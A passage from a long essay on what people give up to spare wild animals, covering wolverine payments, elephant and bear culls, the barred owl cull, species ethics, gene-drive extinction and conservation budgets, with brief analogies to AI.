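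The payments may not be the only thing that protected the wolverines. Surveyors count litters at the dens in spring, when snow and light make poaching easiest, and their presence alone may have scared poachers off. Persson and colleagues could not separate the two effects. Finland, which has similar reindeer herding but pays only for dead reindeer, had hardly any wolverine litters in its herding area.

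About ten years later, Persson and two other researchers reported worse results for the scheme in *The Paradox of Success in Conservation Performance Payments* (Pettersson, Persson and Aronsson, 2026), a study of Norrbotten, Sweden's northernmost county. Swedish law requires the state to adjust the payment every year to match costs, but the state left it at 200,000 kronor per litter for two decades and then added only 25,000. Its real value has roughly halved. The Sámi Parliament calculates that the law requires at least 480,000 kronor per litter (University of York, *One of the world’s most famous wildlife coexistence schemes falls short*, 2026). If that is right, herders now lose about 255,000 kronor on every litter, and the incentive to protect females has reversed.

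Norrbotten had two-thirds of Sweden's recorded wolverine litters in the early 2000s and now has less than a third. This is partly because wolverines have spread into southern Sweden and mild winters have made tracks harder to find, but researchers think that numbers in the county have really fallen. SLU's *Crisis for Sweden’s celebrated model for coexistence between carnivores and reindeer herders* (2026) reports that some herders told the researchers they had become "carnivore breeders rather than meat producers".

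The scheme's success made it harder to afford. At 480,000 kronor for each of the 125 litters recorded in 2012, it would cost 60 million kronor a year, more than three times the roughly 18 million the state was paying. A government that pays for living predators is promising to spend more as they multiply. The Swedish government broke that promise, though it never decided to have fewer wolverines.

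The Swedish model has inspired payments for living lions in Africa. CERE's *Using incentive payments to promote human–carnivore coexistence* describes one such scheme, a pilot in Tanzania's Ngorongoro Conservation Area. Hamm, Holmes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Milking the lions* that there is still little research on how well the African schemes work.

### Who bears the cost

Sweden can more easily afford the losses its wolverines cause than poorer countries can afford losses to their predators. *The unequal burden of human-wildlife conflict* (Braczkowski, O'Bryan and colleagues, 2023) estimates the cost to a household of losing one 250-kilogram calf to a predator in each of 133 countries where large carnivores live. The loss equals 4 per cent of a year's average income per person in developed countries and 32 per cent in developing countries. In eight countries, including Mozambique,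 Malawi, Tanzania and Cambodia, one calf is worth more than a year's income.

This is the cost of a single attack and does not account for how often attacks happen. The researchers found that cattle prices differ little between rich and poor countries, so the differences in burden on their map mostly reflect differences in income. The map also uses average incomes for whole provinces or states, and a family that owns cattle may be richer or poorer than its neighbours. But studies of actual losses have also found heavy burdens in poorer countries. Families in one Bhutanese national park lost 17 per cent of their yearly income to tigers and leopards, and people on the edge of the Serengeti lost over 19 per cent to leopards and lions.

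National parks alone cannot solve the problem for poor herders, because 82 per cent of the range of the 18 carnivore species in the study lies outside protected areas. About 89 per cent of the snow leopard's range and 78 per cent of the lion's are in places where losing one calf would cost at least a quarter of a year's income.

Many of the people who most want lions to survive live far from them and lose no cattle. The rule for comparing options has a single decision-maker who both gives weight to the animals and bears the damage they do, but here different people do each. Botswana's president, Mokgweetsi Masisi, made this point in April 2024, when the German government wanted tighter limits on imports of hunting trophies. He offered Germany 20,000 elephants and suggested that Germans try living with them.

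### Elephant culls

Between 1967 and 1994, managers of South Africa's Kruger National Park killed about 14,500 elephants to keep the population near 7,000. They feared that a larger herd would destroy the park's trees. Marksmen in helicopters shot whole family groups, and the park sold the meat, hides and ivory. The cull averaged about 520 elephants a year, or some 7 per cent of the herd, which was roughly how much the herd grew each year by breeding.

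Managers who culled elephants in South Africa's Kruger National Park spared some of the calves and sent them to other reserves. In one of these, Pilanesberg, young males that had grown up without older bulls killed more than 40 white rhinos in the 1990s. The attacks stopped after managers brought in adult bulls.

Kruger's culls ended because people in South Africa and abroad objected to them, although the elephants were doing as much damage to trees as before and the park had the money, helicopters and expertise to continue. By 2006 the elephant population had passed 12,000. Some ecologists wanted to resume culling to protect the trees, while others argued that the park should close its artificial waterholes and let drought and the distance to water limit their numbers. The environment minister consulted scientists that year, and they found no compelling evidence that Kruger needed a large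 cull immediately. In 2008 the government made culling legal again as a last resort, but Kruger has not resumed mass culls.

Further north, drought brought culling back. In August 2024 Namibia's environment ministry announced that hunters would kill 723 wild animals, including 300 zebras, 83 elephants and 30 hippos, and give the meat to hungry people. In September Zimbabwe's parks authority said it would kill 200 elephants in the country's first cull since 1988. In June 2025 it announced a cull of at least 50 more in the Save Valley Conservancy, which by its estimate had 2,550 elephants and room for 800. It had already moved 200 elephants out of the conservancy.

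Both governments said they had too many elephants and that thirsty animals were coming into conflict with people. But Zimbabwe has about 84,000 elephants. If the population grows by even 3 per cent a year, it gains more than 2,500 animals annually, so killing 200 would offset about a month's growth.

The meat from Namibia's cull could not have done much about national hunger. The first 157 animals killed provided almost 57 tonnes, or about 40 grams for each of the 1.4 million Namibians who were short of food. It was still a real help to the villages that received it. Critics suspected that the government was also thinking of the general election that November. The drought made it easier to defend a cull that officials already favoured, because it is harder to object to killing an elephant when people nearby are hungry.

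### Japan's bears

Bears killed 13 people in Japan in 2025, a record. Beech nuts and acorns had been scarce, and bears came looking for food in towns and on farmland that ageing villagers had abandoned. That September a new law let local governments authorise hunters to shoot bears in residential areas. Soldiers went to Akita, one of the worst-hit prefectures, to help set traps, and police officers were allowed to shoot bears with rifles. People killed more than 14,000 bears in response to the attacks, according to Life.ru's *В Японии уничтожили более 14 тысяч медведей после серии нападений на людей* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian.

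That is more than a thousand bears for every person killed, and about a quarter of Japan's bears if official estimates of just over 50,000 are right, though bears are hard to count in forests. Bears breed slowly, and a population that loses a quarter of its members in a year shrinks unless the survivors can increase their number by a third.

The attacks continued in the spring of 2026. Fatal maulings over three months were five times as common as a year earlier, according to CBS News' *Body of suspected bear attack victim found on mountain in Japan*. Between the start of April and 10 June, bears killed four people and injured 23. At least 11 of the 27 victims were in places where people live or farm, according to Xinhua's *Japan sees rising bear attacks, 27 injured or killed across 9 prefectures* (2026). The city of Utsunomiya closed all 94 of its primary and junior high schools during a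 four-day search for one bear, which officials tranquillised. In October, Воробйова's *Села та міста Японії масово атакують ведмеді* (2026) put the year's toll at six dead and about thirty injured.

Bear attacks may kill fewer people in 2026 than in 2025, but it is too early to credit the cull, because attacks also depend on the nut harvest. Officials still try to catch some bears alive. In Maebashi they set a trap for one living in an underground drain. It apparently broke out on 6 December and attacked two residents before it was shot dead, according to News On Japan's *Bear Shot Dead After Attacking Two Residents in Maebashi*.

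Deaths swayed the decision in Japan, but their number alone does not explain it. Elephants kill more than 70 people a year in Sri Lanka, which has less than a fifth of Japan's population. The risk per person is about thirty times the risk from bears in Japan in 2025, yet Sri Lanka does not cull its elephants. Many Sri Lankans revere them, and villagers have lived with the danger for generations. In Japan, attacks rose suddenly and spread to city streets, where people had felt safe.

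### Animals that earn their keep

People will put up with more damage from an animal that brings in money from hunting or tourism. An elephant that tramples a field may then be worth keeping even to villagers who don't care about elephants for their own sake.

Namibia lets rural communities form conservancies, which earn money from the wildlife on their land. Robin Naidoo and colleagues examined the accounts of 77 conservancies in 2016. They calculated that a ban on trophy hunting would leave far fewer able to cover their running costs, and that losing tourism would do less damage. Hunting brings in money sooner because it doesn't require a lodge, and it also provides villagers with meat. Braczkowski and colleagues criticise outsiders who campaign for hunting bans, arguing that bans deprive poor communities of a way to profit from dangerous animals. Tourism is also an unreliable source of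 income. It stopped almost overnight in 2020, when Covid-19 closed the borders, while elephants continued to eat crops.

Hunters nearly wiped out the vicuña, a small wild relative of the llama, for its wool, which is among the finest in the world. Shooting the animal was the easiest way to get the wool. By the 1960s, perhaps 10,000 vicuñas were left in the Andes, out of an original population that may have reached two million. Like bison hunters, vicuña hunters who spared an animal left it for somebody else.

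From 1969 the Andean countries agreed to stop the hunting and trade of vicuñas. Later they let communities round up wild vicuñas, shear and release them, and sell the wool. A vicuña can be worth shearing again every two or three years, so a community with the sole right to shear the local herd has a reason to guard it against poachers. There are now several hundred thousand vicuñas.

Protection brought the vicuña back, and the wool trade deserves only part of the credit that conservationists often give it. The population had already passed 100,000 by the mid-1990s, before most communities had sold much wool. The trade then gave people a reason to tolerate an animal that competes with their sheep and alpacas for grass, but a weaker one than the price of the clothes might suggest, because communities receive little of that money. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Italian brand Loro Piana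 charged about 9,000 dollars for a vicuña sweater, for which a Peruvian community received about 280 dollars.

### What happened to the working horse

The history of domestic horses shows what happens when an animal stops being useful to people. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell by 88 per cent, from about 26.5 million in 1915 to about 3.1 million in 1960, by which time farms had 4.7 million tractors. No government ordered the reduction, and few farmers bore horses any ill will.

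Horses could pull a plough as well in 1960 as in 1915, but by then tractors did the same work for less money. Suppose a team of horses costs 300 dollars a year to keep. If a tractor that does the same work costs 400 dollars a year, even a farmer who cares nothing for horses will keep the team. If the tractor costs 250 dollars, the farmer will keep the horses only if he is willing to pay 50 dollars a year out of affection, and if it costs 100 dollars, he must be willing to pay 200. Usefulness therefore protects a creature only while no cheaper substitute exists, and the same limit would apply to trade between humans and an AI.

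Keeping the horses would have been expensive. In 1915 they ate the crops from about a quarter of the country's harvested farmland, and farmers could later use that land to grow food for people. Slaughterhouses turned many unwanted horses into pet food. But the number of horses fell by an average of just under 5 per cent a year, and a working horse rarely lived much beyond twenty, so farmers could have achieved most of the decline without slaughter, by not breeding replacements.

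The United States has more horses today than in 1960, about 6.7 million by the American Horse Council's 2023 estimate. Most do no farm work. People keep them to ride, race and show, or because they like them.

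## Which animals people value, and how that has changed

Most American horses no longer do work that covers their upkeep, so they depend on people liking them. People like some animals far more than others, and some preferences have changed a lot since the 1970s. People also disagree about whether to care for the individual animal or its species. Someone who cares mainly about species may support shooting hundreds of thousands of healthy owls to protect another species.

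### Two ways of seeing animals

Researchers often measure attitudes to wildlife by asking people how strongly they agree with statements, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 7 for "strongly agree". One American questionnaire has two scales. The domination scale measures how much people see animals as a resource, with statements such as "Fish and wildlife are on earth primarily for people to use." The mutualism scale measures how much they see animals as fellow beings, with statements such as "I view all living things as part of one big family."

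Traditionalists score high on domination and low on mutualism, and mutualists do the reverse. Pluralists score high on both and favour one or the other depending on the situation. Distanced people score low on both and take little interest in wildlife. Ozbenian and Pfaffko (2019) report that in a 2018 survey of nearly 45,000 Americans, 35 per cent were mutualists, 28 per cent traditionalists, 21 per cent pluralists and 15 per cent distanced.

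Mutualists have become more common in the western United States. *Social value shift in favour of biodiversity conservation in the United States* (Manfredo, Teel and colleagues, 2020) compared surveys of 19 western states from 2004, with 12,673 respondents, and from 2017–18, with 20,674. On a simple average of the states, the share of traditionalists fell from 40.1 to 32.8 per cent and that of mutualists rose from 26.6 to 31.5 per cent. Ohio State University reports a smaller fall in traditionalists, 5.7 points, but the paper's figures are probably more reliable because its researchers matched the later sample to the earlier one.

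The change varied by state. The share of mutualists rose from 20.5 to 32.3 per cent in Utah but stayed at about 35 per cent in Colorado. Traditionalists still make up nearly half the population of Wyoming and North Dakota.

These surveys do not measure how much weight people give to animals, because people can agree with a statement without giving anything up. One of the mutualism statements is that animals should have rights similar to those of humans. Yet only about 5 per cent of Americans told Gallup in 2023 that they were vegetarian or vegan, so most mutualists must eat meat.

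### Wolves, bats and raccoons

In 1978 the social ecologist Stephen Kellert had interviewers ask more than 3,000 Americans how much they liked various animals. In 2014 George, Slagle and colleagues asked 1,287 people the same question about 26 of these animals, and they reported the results in *Changes in attitudes toward animals in the United States* (2016). The table gives average ratings for 12 of the animals, on a scale from 1 (strongly like) to 7 (strongly dislike).

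| Animal | 1978 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.70 | 1.78 |
| Swan | 1.97 | 2.47 |
| Butterfly | 2.04 | 1.86 |
| Ladybird | 2.78 | 2.49 |
| Raccoon | 2.80 | 3.47 |
| Wolf | 3.98 | 3.10 |
| Coyote | 4.02 | 3.34 |
| Shark | 4.82 | 3.90 |
| Bat | 5.35 | 3.95 |
| Rat | 6.26 | 5.55 |
| Mosquito | 6.27 | 6.12 |
| Cockroach | 6.45 | 6.11 |

The ranking of animals hardly changed, and wolves rose only from fourteenth to thirteenth. But their average rating went from neutral to mildly favourable, and the share of people who liked them grew by 42 per cent, to a majority. Bats, vultures and sharks gained even more.

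Some of this could be because Kellert used interviewers and George and colleagues used a web form. If people filling in a form avoid extreme answers, hated animals will seem to have become more popular and loved animals less so, which is roughly what happened to bats and swans. This would not explain the result for wolves, whose rating started almost exactly at the midpoint of 4 and moved away from it, so the change in attitudes to wolves is probably real.

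This change is in the average attitude of Americans, most of whom live in cities and will never meet a wolf. Some studies have found that hunters and people who live near wolves became more hostile as wolves returned, but these groups are too small to affect the national average. In 2020, 50.9 per cent of Colorado's voters approved a proposal to bring wolves back. Votes from the cities around Denver got it passed, while most of the western counties where the wolves were to live voted against it.

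Values seem to affect which policies people accept. According to *The changing sociocultural context of wildlife conservation* (2020), support for killing wolves is lower in states with more mutualists.

### Why attitudes changed

In *Wildlife Value Shift Due To An Unexpected Path*, Manfredo and colleagues argue that American attitudes changed in two steps. As Americans became richer, better educated and more urban, they stopped depending on wild animals and had little reason to fear them. They then began to think of animals as more like people, encouraged by films and other media that portray them that way. On this account, the change did not depend on persuading Americans that wildlife was in trouble.

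Mutualism is more clearly linked to city life than to income. In the 2018 data, a state whose urban share was 10 percentage points higher had a share of mutualists about 5.7 points higher. Mutualism also rose more in states that had urbanised faster. Gross domestic product was not clearly linked to either the level of mutualism or its rise. But these results come from only 19 states, and Manfredo and colleagues, who added them at a reviewer's request, warn against drawing causal conclusions.

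Urbanisation was also too slow to account for much of the change by itself. Utah's urban share rose from about 88 to 91 per cent between 2000 and 2010. Judging by the difference between states, that would have added less than two points to its share of mutualists, which rose by almost 12. Younger people replacing older ones cannot explain all of the change either, because the share of mutualists among baby boomers in the 19 states rose from 25.5 to 31.7 per cent. People who were already adults, and mostly already lived in towns, changed their views. The media may have been the cause, but these surveys did not test that.

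Some of the ratings fit the idea that people like an animal more when they are less exposed to the harm it does. Raccoons have moved into American cities, where they raid bins and break into attics, and people like them less than they did. Coyotes live in cities too but mostly come out late at night, so few residents have trouble with them. But George and colleagues describe their own explanations as purely speculative, and Sri Lankans tolerate and revere elephants even though elephants often kill their neighbours.

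### Shooting one owl to save another

In August 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service adopted a plan to shoot up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years in Washington, Oregon and California. The agency aims to save the northern spotted owl, listed as threatened since 1990, and to protect the California spotted owl.

Logging of old forests was the original threat to the northern spotted owl. Barred owls now threaten the species even where the forest is safe. They come from eastern North America and spread west during the twentieth century, probably because settlers planted trees and suppressed fires on the Great Plains, which had been too open for them. They are larger and more aggressive than spotted owls, eat a wider range of prey and live at higher densities, so they drive spotted owls off their territories.

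The service based its plan on an experiment that David Wiens and colleagues reported in 2021. Over several years, researchers removed 2,485 barred owls from parts of five study areas and left the rest of each area alone. Spotted owl numbers then fell by 0.2 per cent a year where barred owls had been removed, compared with 12.1 per cent where they had not. At the faster rate, a population halves in five to six years.

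Trained shooters will attract barred owls with recorded calls and kill them with shotguns. The plan is to keep numbers low in selected areas permanently, because eradication would fail while owls keep arriving from elsewhere. Shooters may kill at most 15,000 owls a year on average, less than 0.5 per cent of North America's barred owls.

Estimates of the cull's cost vary widely. Opponents put it at 1.35 billion dollars, based on killing 450,000 owls at 3,000 dollars each, the rate implied by a 4.5-million-dollar award to the Hoopa Valley Tribe in California for killing about 1,500 owls. Researchers have estimated 4.5 to 12 million dollars a year for the early stages in the northern spotted owl's range, which would be 300 to 800 dollars per owl if 15,000 were killed each year. The opponents assume that a large programme would cost as much per owl as a small one and would reach the maximum of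 450,000 owls. Both assumptions are doubtful, though nobody has run an owl cull on this scale.

Animal welfare groups led by Animal Wellness Action and the Center for a Humane Economy argue that the killing will never end, because new barred owls will replace the dead ones. They also fear that shooters will kill spotted owls by mistake, since the two look alike. They object to treating barred owls as invaders, because the birds are native to the continent and spread across it on their own. Other critics think the government should concentrate on protecting old forest, though forest alone will not help spotted owls if barred owls occupy it.

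John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, proposed a resolution to cancel the plan to shoot barred owls, arguing that the government should not decide which owl gets to exist. The Senate rejected the resolution in October 2025 by 72 votes to 25. Conservation groups had lobbied against it, and so had the timber industry, which feared that cancelling the plan would delay logging in spotted owl habitat in Oregon.

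The group Friends of Animals challenged the earlier experiment in court, arguing that the treaties protecting migratory birds allow the government to kill birds for science only if the research benefits the same species. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2018, so the law does not require research that kills barred owls to benefit barred owls. Friends of Animals and the welfare coalition have also sued over the 2024 plan.

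### Does a species count, or only its members?

The plan to cull barred owls is easy to defend if species are what matters, because the northern spotted owl could disappear, while the barred owl will remain common whatever happens in three western states. But a barred owl presumably has as much to lose from being shot as a spotted owl has from being driven out, so the plan is hard to defend if individuals are what matters. Only a few thousand northern spotted owls are left, and the maximum cull would kill roughly a hundred barred owls for each of them.

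That ratio leaves out both the spotted owls that might hatch in later decades and the owls' prey. Barred owls live at higher densities, so a forest full of them may lose more small animals to owls than a forest with a few spotted owls. Someone who counts individuals would have to include those small animals, but nobody has counted them.

In a founding paper of conservation biology, published in 1985, Michael Soulé attributed intrinsic value (value apart from any use to others) to species but not to individual animals. In *Can killing individual, wild animals directly protect their population?*, Treves, Markosyan and Paquet note recent criticism of this view and hold that individual animals have interests that deserve moral consideration.

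Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether a species matters apart from its individual members, and *The ethics of species extinctions* (Wienhues, Baard and colleagues, 2023) reviews their positions. Holmes Rolston sees a species as a form of life that has sustained itself through time, and calls its destruction by humans a "superkilling", worse than the deaths of all its members added together. Joel Feinberg had argued earlier that only individuals with interests can have rights, so a species has no right to exist. He thought people should protect endangered species for the sake of future humans. According to the Prindle Institute, Paul Taylor regarded a species as merely a class, which would make wiping out a mosquito species no worse than killing the individual mosquitoes, while James Sterba held that a species can itself be harmed.

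The main question is whether a species can be harmed in ways that its individual animals are not. Rolston's view is difficult to accept because a species, unlike a barred owl, cannot feel pain, fear or anything similar. Feinberg's view is awkward too, because if only individuals count, a ranger who can save only one of two drowning owls has no reason to choose the last breeding female of her species over a common bird. Nicholas Agar tries to avoid this result by arguing that a rare animal matters more because the few remaining members of its species need it as a mate.

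The northern spotted owl raises another difficulty because it is only a subspecies, and other spotted owls live in the American Southwest and Mexico. Ian Smith thinks that species have intrinsic value but subspecies do not, so on his theory this one has none. Ronald Sandler bases much of the value of species on the fact that people value them. That would cover the northern spotted owl, but it would make the owl's value depend on human taste.

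### When is it right to make a species extinct?

Genetic engineering has made the deliberate extinction of an animal species, until recently mostly a thought experiment, a practical possibility. In *Deliberate extinction by genome modification*, Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues (2025) ask when it might be acceptable. The 19 authors include ethicists, ecologists and conservation biologists. They define full extinction as the loss of a species everywhere outside holding facilities, so a laboratory could keep some specimens.

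Their strongest candidate is the screwworm. Sterile flies cleared it from North and Central America for a time, but the method is probably too expensive for most of South America. Engineers have built a strain whose female larvae die without the antibiotic tetracycline, so a factory can rear only males by withholding the drug. If workers released these males without sterilising them, the males would pass on the trait and their daughters would die. A gene drive, a genetic change that nearly all of a carrier's offspring inherit, could spread the trait through the wild population for many generations.

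Kaebnick and colleagues argue that screwworms cause terrible suffering and threaten food supplies, and that removing them from North and Central America has caused no known serious ecological damage. Most of the group found the case for full extinction compelling. In The Hastings Center's *The Existential Possibilities for Genome Modification of Species*, four of them explain that livestock suffering moved them most, because people are responsible for animals in their care, and that economic interest alone would not have been enough.

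They reach a different verdict on *Anopheles gambiae* mosquitoes, which spread malaria, even though the disease kills more than half a million people a year. People can get rid of malaria by eliminating *Plasmodium*, the single-celled parasite that causes it, with bed nets, vaccines, better health care and perhaps a gene drive that stops mosquitoes from carrying it. That would also be a deliberate extinction, but they find it easier to justify.

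Rats and mice threaten many island birds. A gene drive that produced offspring of only one sex could clear an island of these rodents more humanely than poison, but a single rat that escaped by boat might carry the drive to the mainland. Kaebnick and colleagues acknowledge that people widely regard rats and mice as pests, but they still would not permit the use of a drive that posed more than a negligible risk of making the species extinct worldwide.

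Kaebnick and colleagues conclude that deliberate full extinction might occasionally be acceptable, "but only extremely rarely". In ASU News' *Gene editing, extinction and ethics* (2025), Kaebnick says that there must be no alternative, the benefits must be significant, people must clearly understand the risks, and the decision must be collective. Texas A&M University's *Study finds ethical justification to eradicate certain harmful species* presents the argument as a longer checklist, but Kaebnick and colleagues deny that any simple criteria could fit every case.

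They also want the people who live with a species to have the main say over removing it locally. Full extinction is a harder case, because people far away also have a stake in whether a species exists. Uruguay's existing programme against the screwworm relies mainly on sterile flies, but Institut Pasteur de Montevideo's *Eradicating One Species to Help Others* (2025) describes a project there that is also exploring genome editing.

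These verdicts seem to rely too heavily on the condition that there be no alternative. Making the screwworm extinct has alternatives, since ranchers can treat wounds and sterile flies kept it out of the United States for decades. These measures are expensive and sometimes fail, but bed nets, an alternative to eliminating the mosquito, sometimes fail too. If removing the mosquito ended malaria even one year sooner than other measures would, it would save about half a million people. Kaebnick and colleagues can fairly reply that suppressing mosquitoes in some places for a time, which they think might prove necessary in Africa, could achieve this without extinction. Whether it could depends on cost and speed, which their argument does not settle.

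When the screwworm returned to Texas in 2026, Kaebnick also wrote in The Hastings Center's *Flesh-eating Worms Grab Attention. How Should Attention Affect Policy?* that he worried one well-justified extinction could make it politically easier to carry out others with much weaker justifications. He asks, too, whether disgust distorts people's judgement. The pictures of infested flesh he shows in his talks help audiences grasp the suffering but may also get them carried away.

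On the day the paper came out, the biologist Marc Güell gave a less restrictive version of its argument. Science Media Centre Spain's *An article analyses the ethical challenges of extinguishing species through genetic modification* (2025) quoted him as saying that the paper had found extinction apparently justifiable for the malaria mosquito as well as the screwworm.

### What favoured animals have in common

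The two owls look alike, and there is no reason to think that one suffers more than the other. The government protects one and shoots the other because of how rare each species is and where it is native, which are facts about a population and its history. The plan that allows barred owls to be shot in Oregon does not apply to them in Ohio. *Species nativeness as a cultural paradigm in conservation* (2025) treats the preference for native species as part of the culture of conservation and urges scientists to reflect on it.

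Looks also affect how much people value an animal. Americans prefer ladybirds (rated 2.49) to cockroaches (6.11), though nobody has shown that ladybirds feel more than cockroaches do. They prefer butterflies to rats by an even wider margin, although the evidence that animals feel pain is much stronger for rats than for butterflies. People may dislike rats and cockroaches partly because they spoil food and spread disease, but harm to people doesn't seem to explain all the ratings, since sharks can kill swimmers and are still rated better than wasps.

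Kaebnick and colleagues suspect that a dislike of parasites, and an old habit of ranking some creatures above others, may make people more willing to eradicate screwworms. Conservationists show a similar bias when they save a rare animal but kill the parasites that live only on it. Vets deloused the last California condors to protect them, and the condor louse is thought to have died out as a result.

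People still give some weight to an animal's own interests. The case against the screwworm rests largely on the suffering of cattle and sheep, and one argument for gene drives is that rats would not have to die of poison. But suffering seems to affect policy most when the victim is an animal that people already like or look after.

People who want to protect wildlife disagree about whether to alter it genetically. In October 2025 IUCN members adopted a policy that lets conservationists consider genetic engineering case by case. The policy neither supports nor opposes the technology, according to IUCN (2025). Revive & Restore's *Innovation Wins* (2025), a supporter's account, reports that 88 per cent voted for it. A rival motion for a moratorium on releasing engineered wild species lost by a single vote, according to *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025) by GMWatch, which opposed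 the outcome.

Concern for individual animals can lead to even larger changes. One statement on the mutualism scale expresses support for a world where people and wildlife "can live side by side without fear", but wild animals fear predators as well as people. Jeff McMahan and a few other philosophers argue that there are reasons to let predatory species die out, or to drive them to extinction, because of the suffering they cause their prey. Concern for zebras could then be a reason to eliminate lions. Most environmental ethicists who have discussed the idea reject it, either because they doubt that anyone could carry it out without doing more harm or because they think people should not redesign nature.

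## How much people spend on sparing animals, and what is lost anyway

Budgets are a better guide than surveys to how much people will give up for animals, because people can tell a survey that animals matter without giving anything up. People spend between about 0.07 and 0.2 per cent of world output on protecting nature, depending on what counts. That is roughly 700 to 2,000 times the one-millionth share in Paul Christiano's argument about AI. Even so, some species have died out that could have been saved for much less than a millionth of a rich country's income.

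### The share of world output

Andrew Deutz and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the world spent 124 to 143 billion dollars on conserving biodiversity in 2019. That was roughly 0.15 per cent of world output, which was about 88 trillion dollars. They put the amount needed at 722 to 967 billion dollars a year, according to a summary by the Paulson Institute (2020), which helped produce the study.

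The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP)'s *State of Finance for Nature 2026* (2026) gives a newer total of 220 billion dollars for spending on "nature-based solutions" in 2023. It equates 571 billion dollars with 0.5 per cent of world output, which implies that world output was about 114 trillion dollars and that the 220 billion was 0.19 per cent of it. The two studies define their subject differently, so the higher figure does not prove that total spending rose. But the part that rich countries gave poorer ones specifically for biodiversity clearly did rise, from 8.2 billion dollars in 2019 to 18.9 billion in 2024, according to The Nature Conservancy's *Finance for nature is rising. Now it must scale* (2026).

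Much of UNEP's 220 billion serves human needs. It includes 66 billion of government spending on farming, forestry and fishing that UNEP counts as sustainable, and about 15 billion each on wastewater and on reducing pollution. The item closest to sparing wild animals is the 82 billion that governments spent at home on biodiversity and landscapes, about 0.07 per cent of world output. This also pays for plants and scenery. The figure is rough, because UNEP assumes that every country spends the same share of a given budget category on nature.

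Grants for particular species are far smaller. Benoit Guénard's team at the University of Hong Kong compiled nearly 15,000 such projects that charities and 37 governments funded internationally between 1992 and 2016. They came to 1.93 billion dollars, according to the university's *Who gets the lion's share?* (2025). That is 77 million a year, or about 1.6 millionths of world output over the period. Total spending on species is far higher, since the United States alone spends more than a billion dollars a year on those it lists as endangered or threatened.

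People also spend heavily on things that harm wildlife. UNEP counts 2.4 trillion dollars of harmful subsidies in 2023, including 1.13 trillion for fossil fuels and 410 billion for farming. The farm subsidies alone are five times what governments spent on biodiversity and landscapes. UNEP adds 4.9 trillion of private finance and concludes that the world spends 30 dollars destroying nature for every dollar protecting it. That ratio is less meaningful than it sounds, because the private figure counts loans, bonds and shares for any activity that puts high pressure on nature, however carefully a company manages it. The subsidies are better evidence of how much weight governments give animals. Governments pay them to help farmers and drivers, and the harm to animals is a by-product, but a government that gave animals much weight would have cut more of them. In 2022 governments agreed to reduce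 or reform harmful subsidies by at least 500 billion dollars a year by 2030. By October 2026, 39 countries and territories had completed the first step, identifying their harmful subsidies.

### The cost of preventing extinctions

*Financial Costs of Meeting Global Biodiversity Conservation Targets* (McCarthy, Donald and colleagues, 2012) estimates that moving each of 1,115 threatened bird species down one category of extinction risk within ten years would cost 1.23 billion dollars a year, or about 1.1 million per species. The estimate is based on experts' cost figures for 211 of those species. Conservationists were already spending about 12 per cent of what was needed.

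The researchers based their estimate for other species on New Zealand, where protecting a threatened bird costs 4.2 times as much as protecting a typical threatened species of another kind. At that ratio, each of the other 13,500 or so threatened species would cost about $260,000 a year to protect, bringing the total to roughly $4.8 billion. If one action often helps several species, the total falls to $3.4 billion.

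The estimate relies heavily on one country's costs and on experts' guesses, and actual recoveries have cost less. McCarthy and colleagues found 25 bird species whose status had improved because of conservation work, at a median cost of $219,000 a year. Many of these species lived on small islands, where there is less land to manage. The most endangered birds also tend to be the cheapest to help, because they have the smallest ranges.

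The Red List now includes about three times as many threatened species as this estimate covered, partly because assessors have examined more plants and animals. Scaling the higher estimate in proportion and adjusting for inflation gives about $20 billion a year, a quarter of what governments already spend on biodiversity and landscapes.

| | Billion dollars a year | Millionths of world output |
|---|---|---|
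| Spending on nature-based solutions, 2023 | 220 | about 1,900 |
| Government spending on biodiversity and landscapes, 2023 | 82 | about 720 |
| Cost of improving the status of every threatened species, 2012 estimate | 3.4–4.8 | about 45–63 |
| International grants for particular species, average for 1992–2016 | 0.08 | about 1.6 |

Land costs much more than rescue work. McCarthy and colleagues estimated that protecting and managing all the most important land sites for wildlife would cost 76 billion dollars a year. Most of that would compensate people for not farming the land. Existing parks have the same kind of cost, but conservation budgets don't include it, so spending totals understate what people give up for wildlife.

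Restoring animals across their range costs even more. In *The cost of recovering Australia's threatened species*, Reside, Carwardine and colleagues (2025) costed every measure needed to recover 1,657 threatened species wherever they live in Australia. The total was 583 billion Australian dollars a year, a quarter of the country's output, and 81 per cent of it was for controlling weeds. In 2019, Brendan Wintle and colleagues had used American recovery budgets to estimate that Australia could recover its listed species for about 1.7 billion Australian dollars a year. The 2025 estimate is more than 300 times as large, mainly because it covers removing threats across the whole continent. Keeping a remnant population alive is cheap, and someone who cares only slightly about a species might pay for that and nothing more.

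### Which animals get the money

In 1996 the economists Andrew Metrick and Martin Weitzman compared what American agencies spent on different threatened vertebrates. Larger animals got more money. Species in greater danger tended to get less, although the government had a system for ranking species by priority. A later study by Bellon, cited in *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions*, found that a species' popularity on the internet had more effect on federal funding than its official priority.

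Guénard's team found a similar pattern in international grants. Birds and mammals received 85 per cent of the money for vertebrates, and amphibians received 2.8 per cent, according to Marcellus' *Wildlife conservation funds biased against smaller species*. More than a thousand reptile species are threatened, but seven species of sea turtle received 87 per cent of the money for reptiles. Nearly a third of all the funding went to species that were not threatened, and almost 94 per cent of threatened species got nothing, Guénard says in Focusing on Wildlife's *Most Conservation Funding Goes to Large, 'Charismatic' Vertebrates*.

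Commercial value also affects how much money a species receives. America's six listed species of salmon receive on average 170 times as much as its other listed marine fish, according to the Australian Marine Conservation Society's *The cost of saving marine species* (2025). The society left salmon out when it estimated that saving Australia's 95 threatened marine species would cost 340 million Australian dollars a year.

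Spending on popular animals can help unpopular ones that share their habitat. McCarthy and colleagues found that only a fifth of the cost of helping threatened birds was for measures, such as captive breeding, that benefit a single species. But money spent on elephants or turtles does little for a small animal that needs its own conservation measures.

### The Christmas Island pipistrelle

The Christmas Island pipistrelle was a bat that weighed about 4 grams and lived only on Christmas Island, an Australian territory in the Indian Ocean that is mostly national park. In *The contribution of policy, law, management, research, and advocacy failings*, Woinarski, Garnett and colleagues (2017) investigated its extinction and two others as a coroner would investigate a death.

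The bat was common in the mid-1980s, but by the mid-1990s it was declining fast. The government listed it as endangered in 2001 and adopted a recovery plan in 2004. The plan did not include captive breeding, because its writers assumed other measures would work. Researchers never established the cause of the decline, though they suspected introduced predators such as the giant centipede and the wolf snake. In 2008 the government's main environmental grants programme rejected an application for money to look for the cause.

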